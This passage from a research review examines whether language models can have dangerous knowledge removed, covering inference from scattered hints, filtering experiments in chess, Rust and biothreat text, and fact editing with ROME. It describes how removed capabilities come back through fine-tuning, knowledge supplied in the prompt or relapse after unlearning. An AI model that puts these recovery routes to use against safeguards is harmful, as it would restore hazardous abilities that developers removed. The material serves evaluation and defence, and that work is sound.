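A model can also infer a missing fact during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine hints scattered across many training documents to work out a fact that none of the documents states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances from well-known cities to places with labels such as "City 50337". No document gave the real name of a labelled place, but the distances together implied that City 50337 was Paris.

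The training set had 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each of five hidden cities. The experimenters added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a close neighbour wouldn't give away the answer. They asked ten fine-tuned models to name the cities without written reasoning or a reminder of the distances. On average, the models were right 56% of the time. The models also had to choose a typical local food, which requires working out the country first. They gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

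Without fine-tuning, models given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt had no real success at working out the cities. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked them out during training, not when they answered. If so, a model trained on filtered data could finish training knowing a fact that its developer had deleted from that data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) points to a similar result in which models could describe a behaviour after training on examples of it.

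Results on other tasks were weaker. In one, the models learned 19 arithmetic functions from input-output pairs. They could write down most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. They were also poor at combining functions, beating the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one operation after another and by 20% when they had to add or subtract, even though they had practised such combinations on other functions.

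Treutlein and colleagues compare the hidden city to a dangerous fact that a developer has deleted. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was and only had to match a label to it, whereas a developer who deletes a dangerous fact is trying to leave nothing to match. The arithmetic task is a closer comparison, since models also learned unusual functions such as x + 883. Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in safety-relevant settings, where the fact would be more complicated and the hints less tidy. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

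Models have since improved at combining facts without writing out the steps. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported tests on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. The improvement has not been steady, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

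The scores are harder to interpret because the questions concern real facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's, without working out the year. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

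Models can also fail when both facts are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting statements. A small model they trained on such problems guessed for a long time and then abruptly reached 100% accuracy, so testing it just before the jump would have given an evaluator little warning.

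Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain one reason a model can fail to combine facts it knows. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts and some two-hop combinations of them. The model eventually answered new combinations perfectly if both facts had appeared in other combinations during training. If it had learned the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued.

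The lower layers worked out the intermediate answer correctly in either case. The upper layers then had to use it to look up the second fact. They had never learned to look up facts that the model had seen only in isolation, because the lower layers had looked those up and the upper layers had only passed on the result.

This barrier was easy to overcome. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on individual facts, without any two-hop examples, and the model became much better at the combinations it had failed. It also improved when they designed the network to run its input through the same layers twice. Written reasoning probably works in a similar way, because a model that writes down the intermediate answer can then process it from the first layer.

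The third premise therefore holds for many simple combinations when the model can write out its reasoning, but less reliably when it can't. None of these experiments involved a task nearly as long or as uncertain as making a weapon.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that can't derive something from its own knowledge may be able to do so with a user's help. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that users can put deleted knowledge back through the prompt. This works through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from a description or examples in the prompt.

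They illustrate this with a toy example in which a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Suppose a developer has perfectly deleted the concept of a tiger. A user can still define a "florp" as a big, striped cat and then ask about florps. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete one of the features in the definition. But "big" and "striped" are also needed for zebras, and ears, eyes and tails are needed for cats, so any deletion would damage a concept the developer wanted to keep.

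Retraining from scratch does not help, because a model that has never read about tigers can understand the definition just as well. For dangerous capabilities, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to have limits too, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

The paper makes an argument and contains no experiments. The problem it describes is more serious the less the user has to supply. A user can define a tiger in one line, and the model supplies everything else. If the missing knowledge were instead a long protocol with fifty settings found by trial and error, the user would already need to have the protocol to type it in.

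The user may not have to supply anything if the model can search for information. Shumailov and colleagues define a model's knowledge to include both what it stores in its weights and the documents it can retrieve. A model connected to the web could look up a fact that its developer had deleted. A claim about removal has to specify which tools and documents the model may use and how long it may reason.

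### Where the argument stops

The second premise fails for arbitrary facts, which the model can't derive from anything else it knows. A random eight-character password made of letters and digits is one of 62⁸ possibilities, or about 218 trillion, and general knowledge doesn't make any of them more likely than another. A model that has lost the password, and has no record or hint of it elsewhere, can only guess, however much it reasons.

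Many experimental results are arbitrary in practice. The laws of physics may determine which of twenty enzyme variants best survives heating, but if nobody can do the calculation, people have to find out in a laboratory. Barez and colleagues hold that unlearning is most viable for removing specific, identifiable data points to protect privacy.

A capability can depend on an arbitrary fact even if all its other components are general. Opening a particular safe requires generally useful knowledge of how dials and locks work, plus a combination that is useful only for that safe. If a developer deletes the combination, the model can no longer tell anyone how to open the safe, but it loses nothing else. Some dangerous tasks may depend on similar details, such as a measured quantity or a trick that took years to discover. A developer could then block the capability with little loss of other abilities,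 at least until somebody supplied the detail or found another way to do the task. The argument alone isn't enough to establish how many dangerous tasks are like this, because that depends on the details of each task.

Even if a dangerous capability can be derived from general ones, a model may not complete the derivation, which proponents of the argument also tend to overlook. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the derivation about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. How much failure matters depends on the task. A user who can check an answer instantly may not mind making eight attempts on average to get a correct one, but a user who needs weeks of laboratory work to test each answer will mind a great deal. Since a modest gain in reliability per step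 makes such a large difference, a finding that one model can't rebuild a capability is weak evidence that its successor can't.

Finally, a model that has all the components of a capability may still be unable to combine them. Zhang and colleagues' model had learned both facts but failed to connect them until the researchers changed its training or design. The comparison model in the distillation study's arithmetic experiment could already add, but it failed many multiplication and division problems even after fine-tuning on them. This model was small, and a larger one that could write out its working might have done better.

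The amount of training needed to get from general capabilities to a dangerous one will differ from one dangerous capability to another, and it can't be inferred from a list of shared components. Experimenters can measure it by withholding the training data for one skill and keeping the rest, as they have with chess models never trained on replies to check.

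## What models learn when a skill's training data are withheld

Chess suits this kind of experiment because its rules determine exactly which positions belong to a skill. When a player's king is in check, the only legal moves are those that end the check. An experimenter can find every such position in a set of games, stop a model from learning the replies, and see how much of the skill the model acquires anyway. In the preprint *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) did this with models that learn chess from lists of moves. They ran similar experiments on Othello, nested brackets, strings of characters that describe molecules, and web text.

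### Dropping the targets and keeping the text

A target is a token that a model has to predict in training, and the training loss adds up the errors on all the targets. Marosi and Antal use a method called target thinning, which keeps only a share f of a skill's targets in the loss and leaves the text unchanged. With f = 0, their chess model still receives every reply to check as input when it predicts later moves, but training never adjusts its weights to predict those replies. About 7% of the positions are in check, so most of the training is unaffected.

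Competence at the skill is the probability the model gives to legal escapes, divided by the total it gives to legal escapes and to moves that leave the king under attack. A model that gives 60% to escapes and 20% to unsafe moves has a competence of 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75.

Larger models and longer training improve play in every position, so comparing models of different general quality would show little about the effect of the missing targets. Marosi and Antal therefore compare models at equal background loss, the average prediction error, in nats, on new positions outside the thinned class. In chess models with 9.7 million weights, keeping only 10% of the in-check targets meant that background loss had to fall 0.40 nats further before competence reached 0.70. Dropping the same number of randomly chosen targets caused no such delay.

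Model size made little difference to the delay, which stayed between 0.29 and 0.49 nats in models with 9.7 million to 3 billion weights. Discarding whole games that contain a check, which is closer to how developers filter documents, produced 78–87% as much delay as thinning.

### Support from the rest of the corpus

Marosi and Antal also derive how far thinning should lower competence. They assume that a model's prediction in a position is a weighted average of the moves that followed similar positions in training. The skill's own examples carry weight f, and the moves in them always end the check. The other examples come from positions outside check that the network represents in the same way, and some of their moves would leave the king under attack. Adding more of the skill's own examples raises the weight on legal escapes and adds none to unsafe moves. The odds of a legal escape (its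 probability divided by that of unsafe moves) therefore rise in a straight line with f:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Here odds(1) belongs to an unfiltered model and odds(0) to a filtered model that kept none of the targets, both at the same background loss. Let t be the number for which t/(1 + t) = odds(0)/odds(1). Dividing the equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives

ln odds(f) − ln odds(1) = ln((f + t)/(1 + t))

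So t measures how much the rest of the corpus supports the skill, relative to what the skill's own targets add. In the chess models, t fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. The table gives the formula's results for both values.

| Support t | Share of targets kept f | Odds relative to the unfiltered model | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.217 | −1.53 |
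| 0.15 | 0 | 0.130 | −2.04 |
| 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.113 | −2.18 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 | −4.21 |

A weak model trained with none of the targets has about an eighth of the unfiltered model's odds, while a stronger one has about a sixty-eighth. Keeping a tenth of the targets helps the weak model a little and the stronger one a lot. A model that keeps a tenth of its targets should not fall below a tenth of the unfiltered odds, however small t becomes. A filter that misses some of the relevant data can therefore lower the odds only so far, and the data it misses matter more as models improve.

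The formula applies to each position separately. The overall score pools all the positions, and its log odds move by only 55–67% as much.

The rows with f = 0 don't test the formula, because t comes from a model trained with none of the targets. The formula has to predict models trained with only some of the targets, and in chess it does. Its typical error over 15 of these thinned models, each with 9.7 million weights, was 0.039 in log odds, against 0.92 for a version that ignored the rest of the corpus. It was less accurate on six skills in Othello, molecules, brackets and web text, where it missed by 0.26 to 1.7 without any adjustment, although a version with two fitted parameters did better. So the size of t for one skill doesn't predict its size for another, and nobody has measured t for a dangerous capability.

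The support seems to come disproportionately from closely related material. When Marosi and Antal also dropped the targets in positions where the king is not in check but a careless move would expose it, t fell by 63%. Dropping the targets in two randomly chosen groups of positions instead lowered it by 33% and 19%. A developer could weaken a capability further by filtering neighbouring topics too, though this would cause more collateral damage.

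### What the filtered chess models could do

A chess model with 64 million weights, trained without the in-check targets, gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for the unfiltered model. By this measure, the filtered model had largely failed to learn that it must respond to a check.

The filtered model was much better at choosing among the legal replies. In positions with at least two, its top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the unfiltered model and 30% expected by chance.

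The filtered model could still have learned from the many millions of replies to check in its input, even though it never had to predict them. Marosi and Antal therefore trained further models only on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for unfiltered models.

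Choosing well among legal replies is a lenient test, because the experimenters have already excluded the illegal ones and a good move is often good whether or not the king is in check. A stricter test compared the same two quiet moves in pairs of positions, where only one move was legal in the first position and only the other was legal in the second. A model that ignored the board would never prefer the legal move in both. Models that had never seen a check did so in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93–97% for unfiltered models. The filtered models had therefore learned part of the rule, as well as general good play, from the rest of chess, though these results come from a single training run at each size.

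"Replying to check" also turned out to be less of a single skill than its name suggests. A player can answer most checks by capturing the attacker, moving the king or putting a piece in the way, but no piece can block a knight's check. Marosi and Antal took a small model trained on games without checks and taught it 3,072 replies to knight checks. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. An evaluator who tested only knight checks would have concluded that the whole skill had returned.

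### The cost of adding the skill later

Marosi and Antal next put the withheld targets back into the training loss and counted the tokens each model needed before it gave legal replies to check a total probability of 60%. The most advanced checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of each chess run needed at most 0.10–0.78% as many tokens as an untrained network of the same size. The figure rises to 3.1–7.5% if the count includes the 50 warm-up steps before the targets were returned, which had no in-check targets.

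A trained network might learn any new rule faster than an untrained one, so as a control the researchers shuffled the labels of the moves by a fixed scheme and taught the models to answer check with the shuffled moves. An untrained network learned this permuted rule as easily as the true one, to within 6%. From the same filtered checkpoints, however, the permuted rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true one. Most of that difference must reflect something the filtered models had already learned about the true replies. Some of their advantage was general, though. In the smallest models, the permuted rule took up to about 13 times as many tokens as the true one from the most advanced checkpoint, but still no more than a tenth as many as an untrained network needed.

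Filtered models needed fewer tokens to learn the withheld skill as they improved on everything else. To predict the number of tokens, Marosi and Antal take an unfiltered model with the same background loss and measure how far its log odds exceed the level that the filtered model has to reach. They call this excess the surplus. On the line they fitted for chess, a filtered model with no surplus needs about 30% of the tokens required from scratch. With a surplus of 1 it needs about 2%, and with a surplus of 2 about 0.2%. The percentage fell at a similar rate in web text and more slowly in molecular strings, by a factor of about four for each unit of surplus.

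The filtered model's own score was a poor guide to how much training it would need to regain the skill. Among models that scored close to the minimum, the score ranked pairs correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the surplus did so 85% of the time. One molecular model had never trained on the digits that close a ring of atoms, and it gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after those digits were restored as targets, the probability was 0.36. Evaluators who want to know how much training would restore a withheld skill therefore need to test an unfiltered model of similar general ability as well as the filtered one.

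### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion weights

Marosi and Antal's largest models had 7 billion weights and were trained on web text. In one experiment, they withheld the training targets that state a country's capital, then returned them at six points in each of two training runs. They measured how much text each model needed before it assigned a 20% probability to the correct capital among 102 possible answers. From the three latest points, one run needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens required when training from scratch, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. From the three earlier points, neither run reached 20% within the tokens allowed.

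This result concerns arbitrary facts, since nobody can work out from first principles that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Yet teaching one of these models a shuffled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as teaching it the true list, compared with 1.3 times when training a model from scratch. The models had evidently already learned something about the true pairs, probably because the method dropped only mentions of the capital within 128 tokens after the country's name, which left other text connecting the two.

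In another experiment, Marosi and Antal filtered out all but 3% of the usual share of documents about the programming language Rust. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for the unfiltered one. They then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text. The model closed half of the gap after 9.4 million tokens, only about 21,000 of which were Rust. That was about 98% fewer than the 450 million tokens of the same mixture that an untrained model needed to become as accurate. To close nine tenths of the gap, the filtered model needed 13% of the tokens that a model trained from scratch needed.

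The saving is smaller if we count the Rust that got through the filter. The filtered model had already read about 259,000 tokens of it, and including these, it needed 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model to reach the halfway point. A test of whether the models' programs compiled gave similar results. When the filtered model first regained access to Rust, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After another 500 million tokens of ordinary text, the figures were 37% and 41%.

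These larger models are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The unfiltered one was trained on only 3.9 billion tokens, far fewer than is normal for its size, and the Rust experiment used one model of each kind. Most of the other results come from networks with fewer than 500 million weights, often with one run per condition. All the skills are harmless. Apart from the Rust programs, the tests covered only one or a few tokens at a time, whereas a dangerous task may need thousands of correct steps.

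### Filtered models and unlearned ones

The chess models also allow a fairly direct estimate of the restoration ratio, which compares the training needed to restore a capability to an altered model with the training needed to teach it to a filtered one. Marosi and Antal took models that had learned to answer check and removed the skill in several ways. They stopped training some models on the in-check targets so that they would forget the skill. In others, they removed it by gradient ascent, or by pushing the model's internal state on in-check positions towards a random direction, much as RMU does. They then resumed training on the in-check targets and compared these models with filtered ones that started at the same performance.

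The filtered models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the altered models, so the altered models' restoration ratio is between 0.05 and 0.2. The true ratio would be lower, because matching the starting performance leaves out any training the filtered model needed to reach that performance. None of these methods comes close to meeting Google DeepMind's standard, under which complete removal gives a ratio near 1.

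The range is specific to chess. For ring closure in molecular strings, filtered models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens, a ratio of roughly 0.09 to 0.25. For subject-verb agreement in web text, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, a ratio of about 0.4 to 1.25. The last result does not show successful removal, because the methods never brought the skill down to the level of a model that had not learned it. When the altered model starts with much of its skill intact, matching the starting points hides most of what it kept.

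Some unlearned models regained the skill without further training on it. Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary chess training with the in-check targets still withheld. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned by gradient ascent recovered to a competence of 0.81–0.91, while the competence of filtered models changed by less than 0.03. The gradient-ascent models had clearly kept what produced the skill.

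If the comparison model were an untrained network, even the filtered chess models, which had never learned to answer check, would fail the standard badly. They needed less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained network did, so their ratio would be below 0.01. These measurements show that the pattern in the invented virology figures, from the earlier discussion of restoration cost, occurs in practice.

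### Filtering medical text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested filtering on a broad subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked individual medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model read these tokens but was not trained to predict them, as in target thinning with f = 0. In another, a placeholder replaced the tokens, so the model never saw them. For a third set of models, a similar classifier removed whole documents from the training text.

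Filtering worked better in larger models. A 1.8-billion-weight model filtered with the placeholder predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For a model filtered by removing documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Even a small increase in the classifier's rate of wrong labels made filtering much less effective.

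Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They included an unfiltered model that had been through RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed a thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with placeholders, a third as many as the one that had read the medical tokens without predicting them, and two-thirds as many as the one trained on filtered documents. Its restoration ratio is about 0.08, 0.33 or 0.67, depending on which filtered model is the comparison. All three are reasonable choices for "a model trained without medical data", so anyone making a claim about removal has to specify how the comparison model's developer filtered the data.

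The same filter left a wider deficit in larger models, but repairing it took less fine-tuning data relative to their pretraining data. Marosi and Antal put this amount at under 0.2% of the pretraining tokens.

The deficit can grow while the training needed to add the skill shrinks, because the two measure different things. The deficit is the gap between the filtered model and an unfiltered one. As background loss in the chess models fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the unfiltered model's odds of a legal escape grew fivefold and the filtered model's grew by half, so the filtered model improved but fell further behind. The training needed to add the skill depends on how much the model still has to learn when it is first trained on examples of it, and a model that understands the rest of the game well has less to learn. Marosi and Antal predict the amount of training from the unfiltered model's performance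 at the same background loss, which is also the upper end of the gap. When that performance improves and the filtered model's hardly does, the gap widens and the predicted amount of training falls.

A developer who reports a large gap between filtered and unfiltered models has therefore shown that the filter works against users who can only send prompts. The gap is weak evidence that the filter would work against an attacker who has the weights and some relevant data. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter or from material in the prompt. In that case, even the gap could start to shrink at larger scales than they tested.

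### Filtering text on biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment closest to a real danger, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to the biology questions in WMDP. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to let some flagged documents back into the final stage of training.

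They also made the test stricter, because a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. One revised version leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another, the evaluator compares the probability the model gives to each option, and the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on this second version and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

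O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Similarly, the chess models regained unlearned skills during unrelated training but did not acquire skills they had never learned.

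This resistance is hard to reconcile with how quickly the Rust model recovered. Marosi and Antal note that 300 million tokens is 0.055% of the biology models' pretraining, while they continued training their Rust model for up to 13% of its training tokens. But all of the text in the biology attack was relevant, whereas Rust made up about 0.2% of the text in the Rust experiment. The biology models resisted an attack with thousands of times as many relevant tokens as the training that closed half of the Rust gap.

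This has several possible explanations. The Rust model had already seen some Rust. It could also score well on its test by predicting terms that recur constantly in Rust code, while WMDP's questions cover many separate findings, each of which may appear in only a few papers. O'Brien and colleagues also changed the weights more gently, using less than a tenth of the learning rate used for Rust, and they acknowledge that other attacks might work better. Neither study separates these explanations. If the second explanation is right, filtering works better against collections of specific facts than against skills with regular patterns.

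O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is a large obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run many more. They suspect that good data would be harder to obtain than computation. Producing the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous text would presumably be harder to assemble. Counting only the tokens needed to restore a capability leaves out the expense of obtaining the data, though an attacker who already has the documents avoids that expense.

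Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt, the weakness Shumailov and colleagues had pointed out. The filtered models answered biology questions well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering training data works on every kind of harmful behaviour. Other experiments had found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. The researchers suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training set, than for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

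### What developers report

Several large developers say that they filter their training data. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most of the leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's Llama project. O'Brien and colleagues' list of such documents includes Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and 2025 publications by OpenAI and Meta. They found that no document on the list gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how much it had removed or how it had judged the result.

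Anthropic gave a fuller account of one experiment in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog. Anthropic tried to filter harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a suitable prompt, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged text that is harmful with the share of harmful text that gets flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Running Claude on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Anthropic used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. Staff reviewed samples of the flagged text by hand and found that it matched what they had meant to remove. Anthropic then pretrained pairs of models to measure the effect of the filtering.

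Outsiders cannot tell from an F1 score how much harmful text reached the model, which is one of the details they would need to estimate how much training would restore the capability. Even a small amount can matter. In the chess experiments, models that had kept 3% of their in-check targets later needed a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models that had kept none.

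## Erasing specific facts

A single arbitrary fact is a better candidate for removal than a broad subject such as medicine, because a developer can define exactly what removing it would mean. Suppose a model has memorised the randomly chosen birthday of an invented person. The target is one question with one right answer among 365 dates. Evaluators don't need to train a comparison model, because a model that never learned the date can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Asked for 1,000 such birthdays, it should get about three right. If an altered model gets 40 right after an attack that doesn't supply the answers, it must have kept some of the dates. If it stays near three under every attack the evaluators can think of, that is the strongest evidence of removal that behaviour can provide. Hazardous facts are seldom this easy to define and test, though some laboratory results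 come close.

Deeb and Roger seem to have removed invented birthdays that a model had learned by fine-tuning, but not facts learned in pretraining. For the pretraining facts, retraining on some of the unlearned facts restored over 88% of the original accuracy on the others. Once Deeb and Roger corrected the birthday dataset, which had given some names two birthdays, retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays did not bring back the rest. They take this partly as a warning that benchmarks like TOFU, which add invented facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is on facts from pretraining. The same definition of removal gave a clear result in both cases.

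### How researchers located factual recall

Much of the evidence on how networks store facts comes from research on editing, which replaces one fact with another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the internal states that a model needs in order to complete a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

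1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the experimenters record its internal state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.

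The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the blocks of neurons, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues proposed that blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers moves the result to the end of the sentence.

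### Rewriting one fact

To test this idea they built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats one matrix of weights W in a middle layer as a memory that returns the value Wk when it receives the key k. The key k\* for a subject is the average pattern of activation at the end of its name, over a range of texts. A search then finds a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer without much changing its general description of the subject. The edited matrix is

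Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia. The formula makes Ŵk\* exactly equal to v\* and, within that constraint, changes the rest of the memory as little as possible.

The edit also changes the memory's response to other subjects whose keys resemble the edited one. For example, suppose each key has two numbers, C is the identity matrix, and k\* is (1, 0). The edit changes the response to k\* by v\* − Wk\* and the response to (0.6, 0.8) by 60% of that amount. The response to (0, 1) does not change.

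Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives results for 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, made one at a time.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Keeps the old answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
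| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the Curie edit, the model described him as a physician who had worked with Joseph Lister. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Changing one matrix changed one fact and left similar facts almost untouched, which is evidence against the view that nothing in a network is separate enough to remove.

But the edits are narrower than a person would expect. They work in one direction, so an edit to what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says about Seattle's most famous landmark, and changing both takes two edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited statement itself. The paper suggests that the method changes "brittle patterns of token expression" more than factual knowledge.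 A developer who wanted to erase a hazardous fact this way would have to find every form in which the model holds it.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, barely helps predict whether an edit to that layer will succeed. For each of 652 facts the model could recall, they compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

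Replacing a fact may be a different problem from erasing one, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasure. They edited the model to make "Spain" less probable after "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Knowing where the model held the fact was hardly more useful for erasing it than for replacing it. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing the fact's location never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in success. The experiments used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights, so larger models could behave differently.

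Tracing placed many of GPT-J's facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit, yet edits within that range usually succeeded. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because every layer adds to the same running total, the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If they are right, the original fact may still be in the weights after such an edit, in which case the edit suppressed the fact rather than removed it. A developer can't infer that a fact is gone because an edit aimed at it succeeded. The result also doesn't show that facts have no location, since Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as informative about where the model carries them.

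### Facts that should change with the edited one

Another way to judge an edit is to ask about its consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, wrote such tests for edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six things should then be true of the edited model:

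- it gives Prince as a sibling of Carminowe;
- it takes Carminowe into account when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings;
- it names Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- it gives the same answer for Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name;
- it still names Tyka Nelson as a sibling;
- it still names the same mother.

They counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. Three methods that edit weights averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. Accuracy on alternative names was at least 86.8% in every setting. But on GPT-2, ROME scored only 26.5% on logical consequences, such as the reversed sibling relation, and 37.6% on facts that should have stayed the same, such as the mother. Well-connected facts were harder. On GPT-J, ROME's score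 on logical consequences was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

These scores overstate the difficulty of removal in one respect, because erasing a fact requires its old consequences to disappear but doesn't require new ones to replace them. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 failed answers and found that the model had kept the old answer in 20.5–27% of ROME's failures. In the rest, it declined to answer, gave a wrong answer or wrote something irrelevant. A developer might accept a refusal to answer about a hazardous fact, but would count a refusal about a harmless one as collateral damage. The samples mixed both kinds of question, so they don't show how often the consequences of an old fact survived.

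The most successful method put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. With the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, it scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. Consistent answers across related questions are therefore not evidence that the weights have changed.

Recent editing research treats the consequences of an edit as part of the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) optimises an edit together with the facts around it. Among the work it cites, ChainEdit follows logical rules from the edited fact to others, and a 2026 paper by Baser, Yildiz and colleagues measures how entangled facts are to predict the ripples. AlphaEdit, also cited, restricts the change to directions that the facts to be preserved do not use. In the two-number example, if the key to preserve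 were (0.6, 0.8), AlphaEdit would confine the change to the direction (0.8, −0.6). The response to the preserved key would then stay the same, while the response to (1, 0) could still change. For removal, the nearest equivalent of ChainEdit is Wang and colleagues' search for the smallest set of supporting facts to delete, since a model can otherwise re-derive the target.

### A guarantee against linear readers

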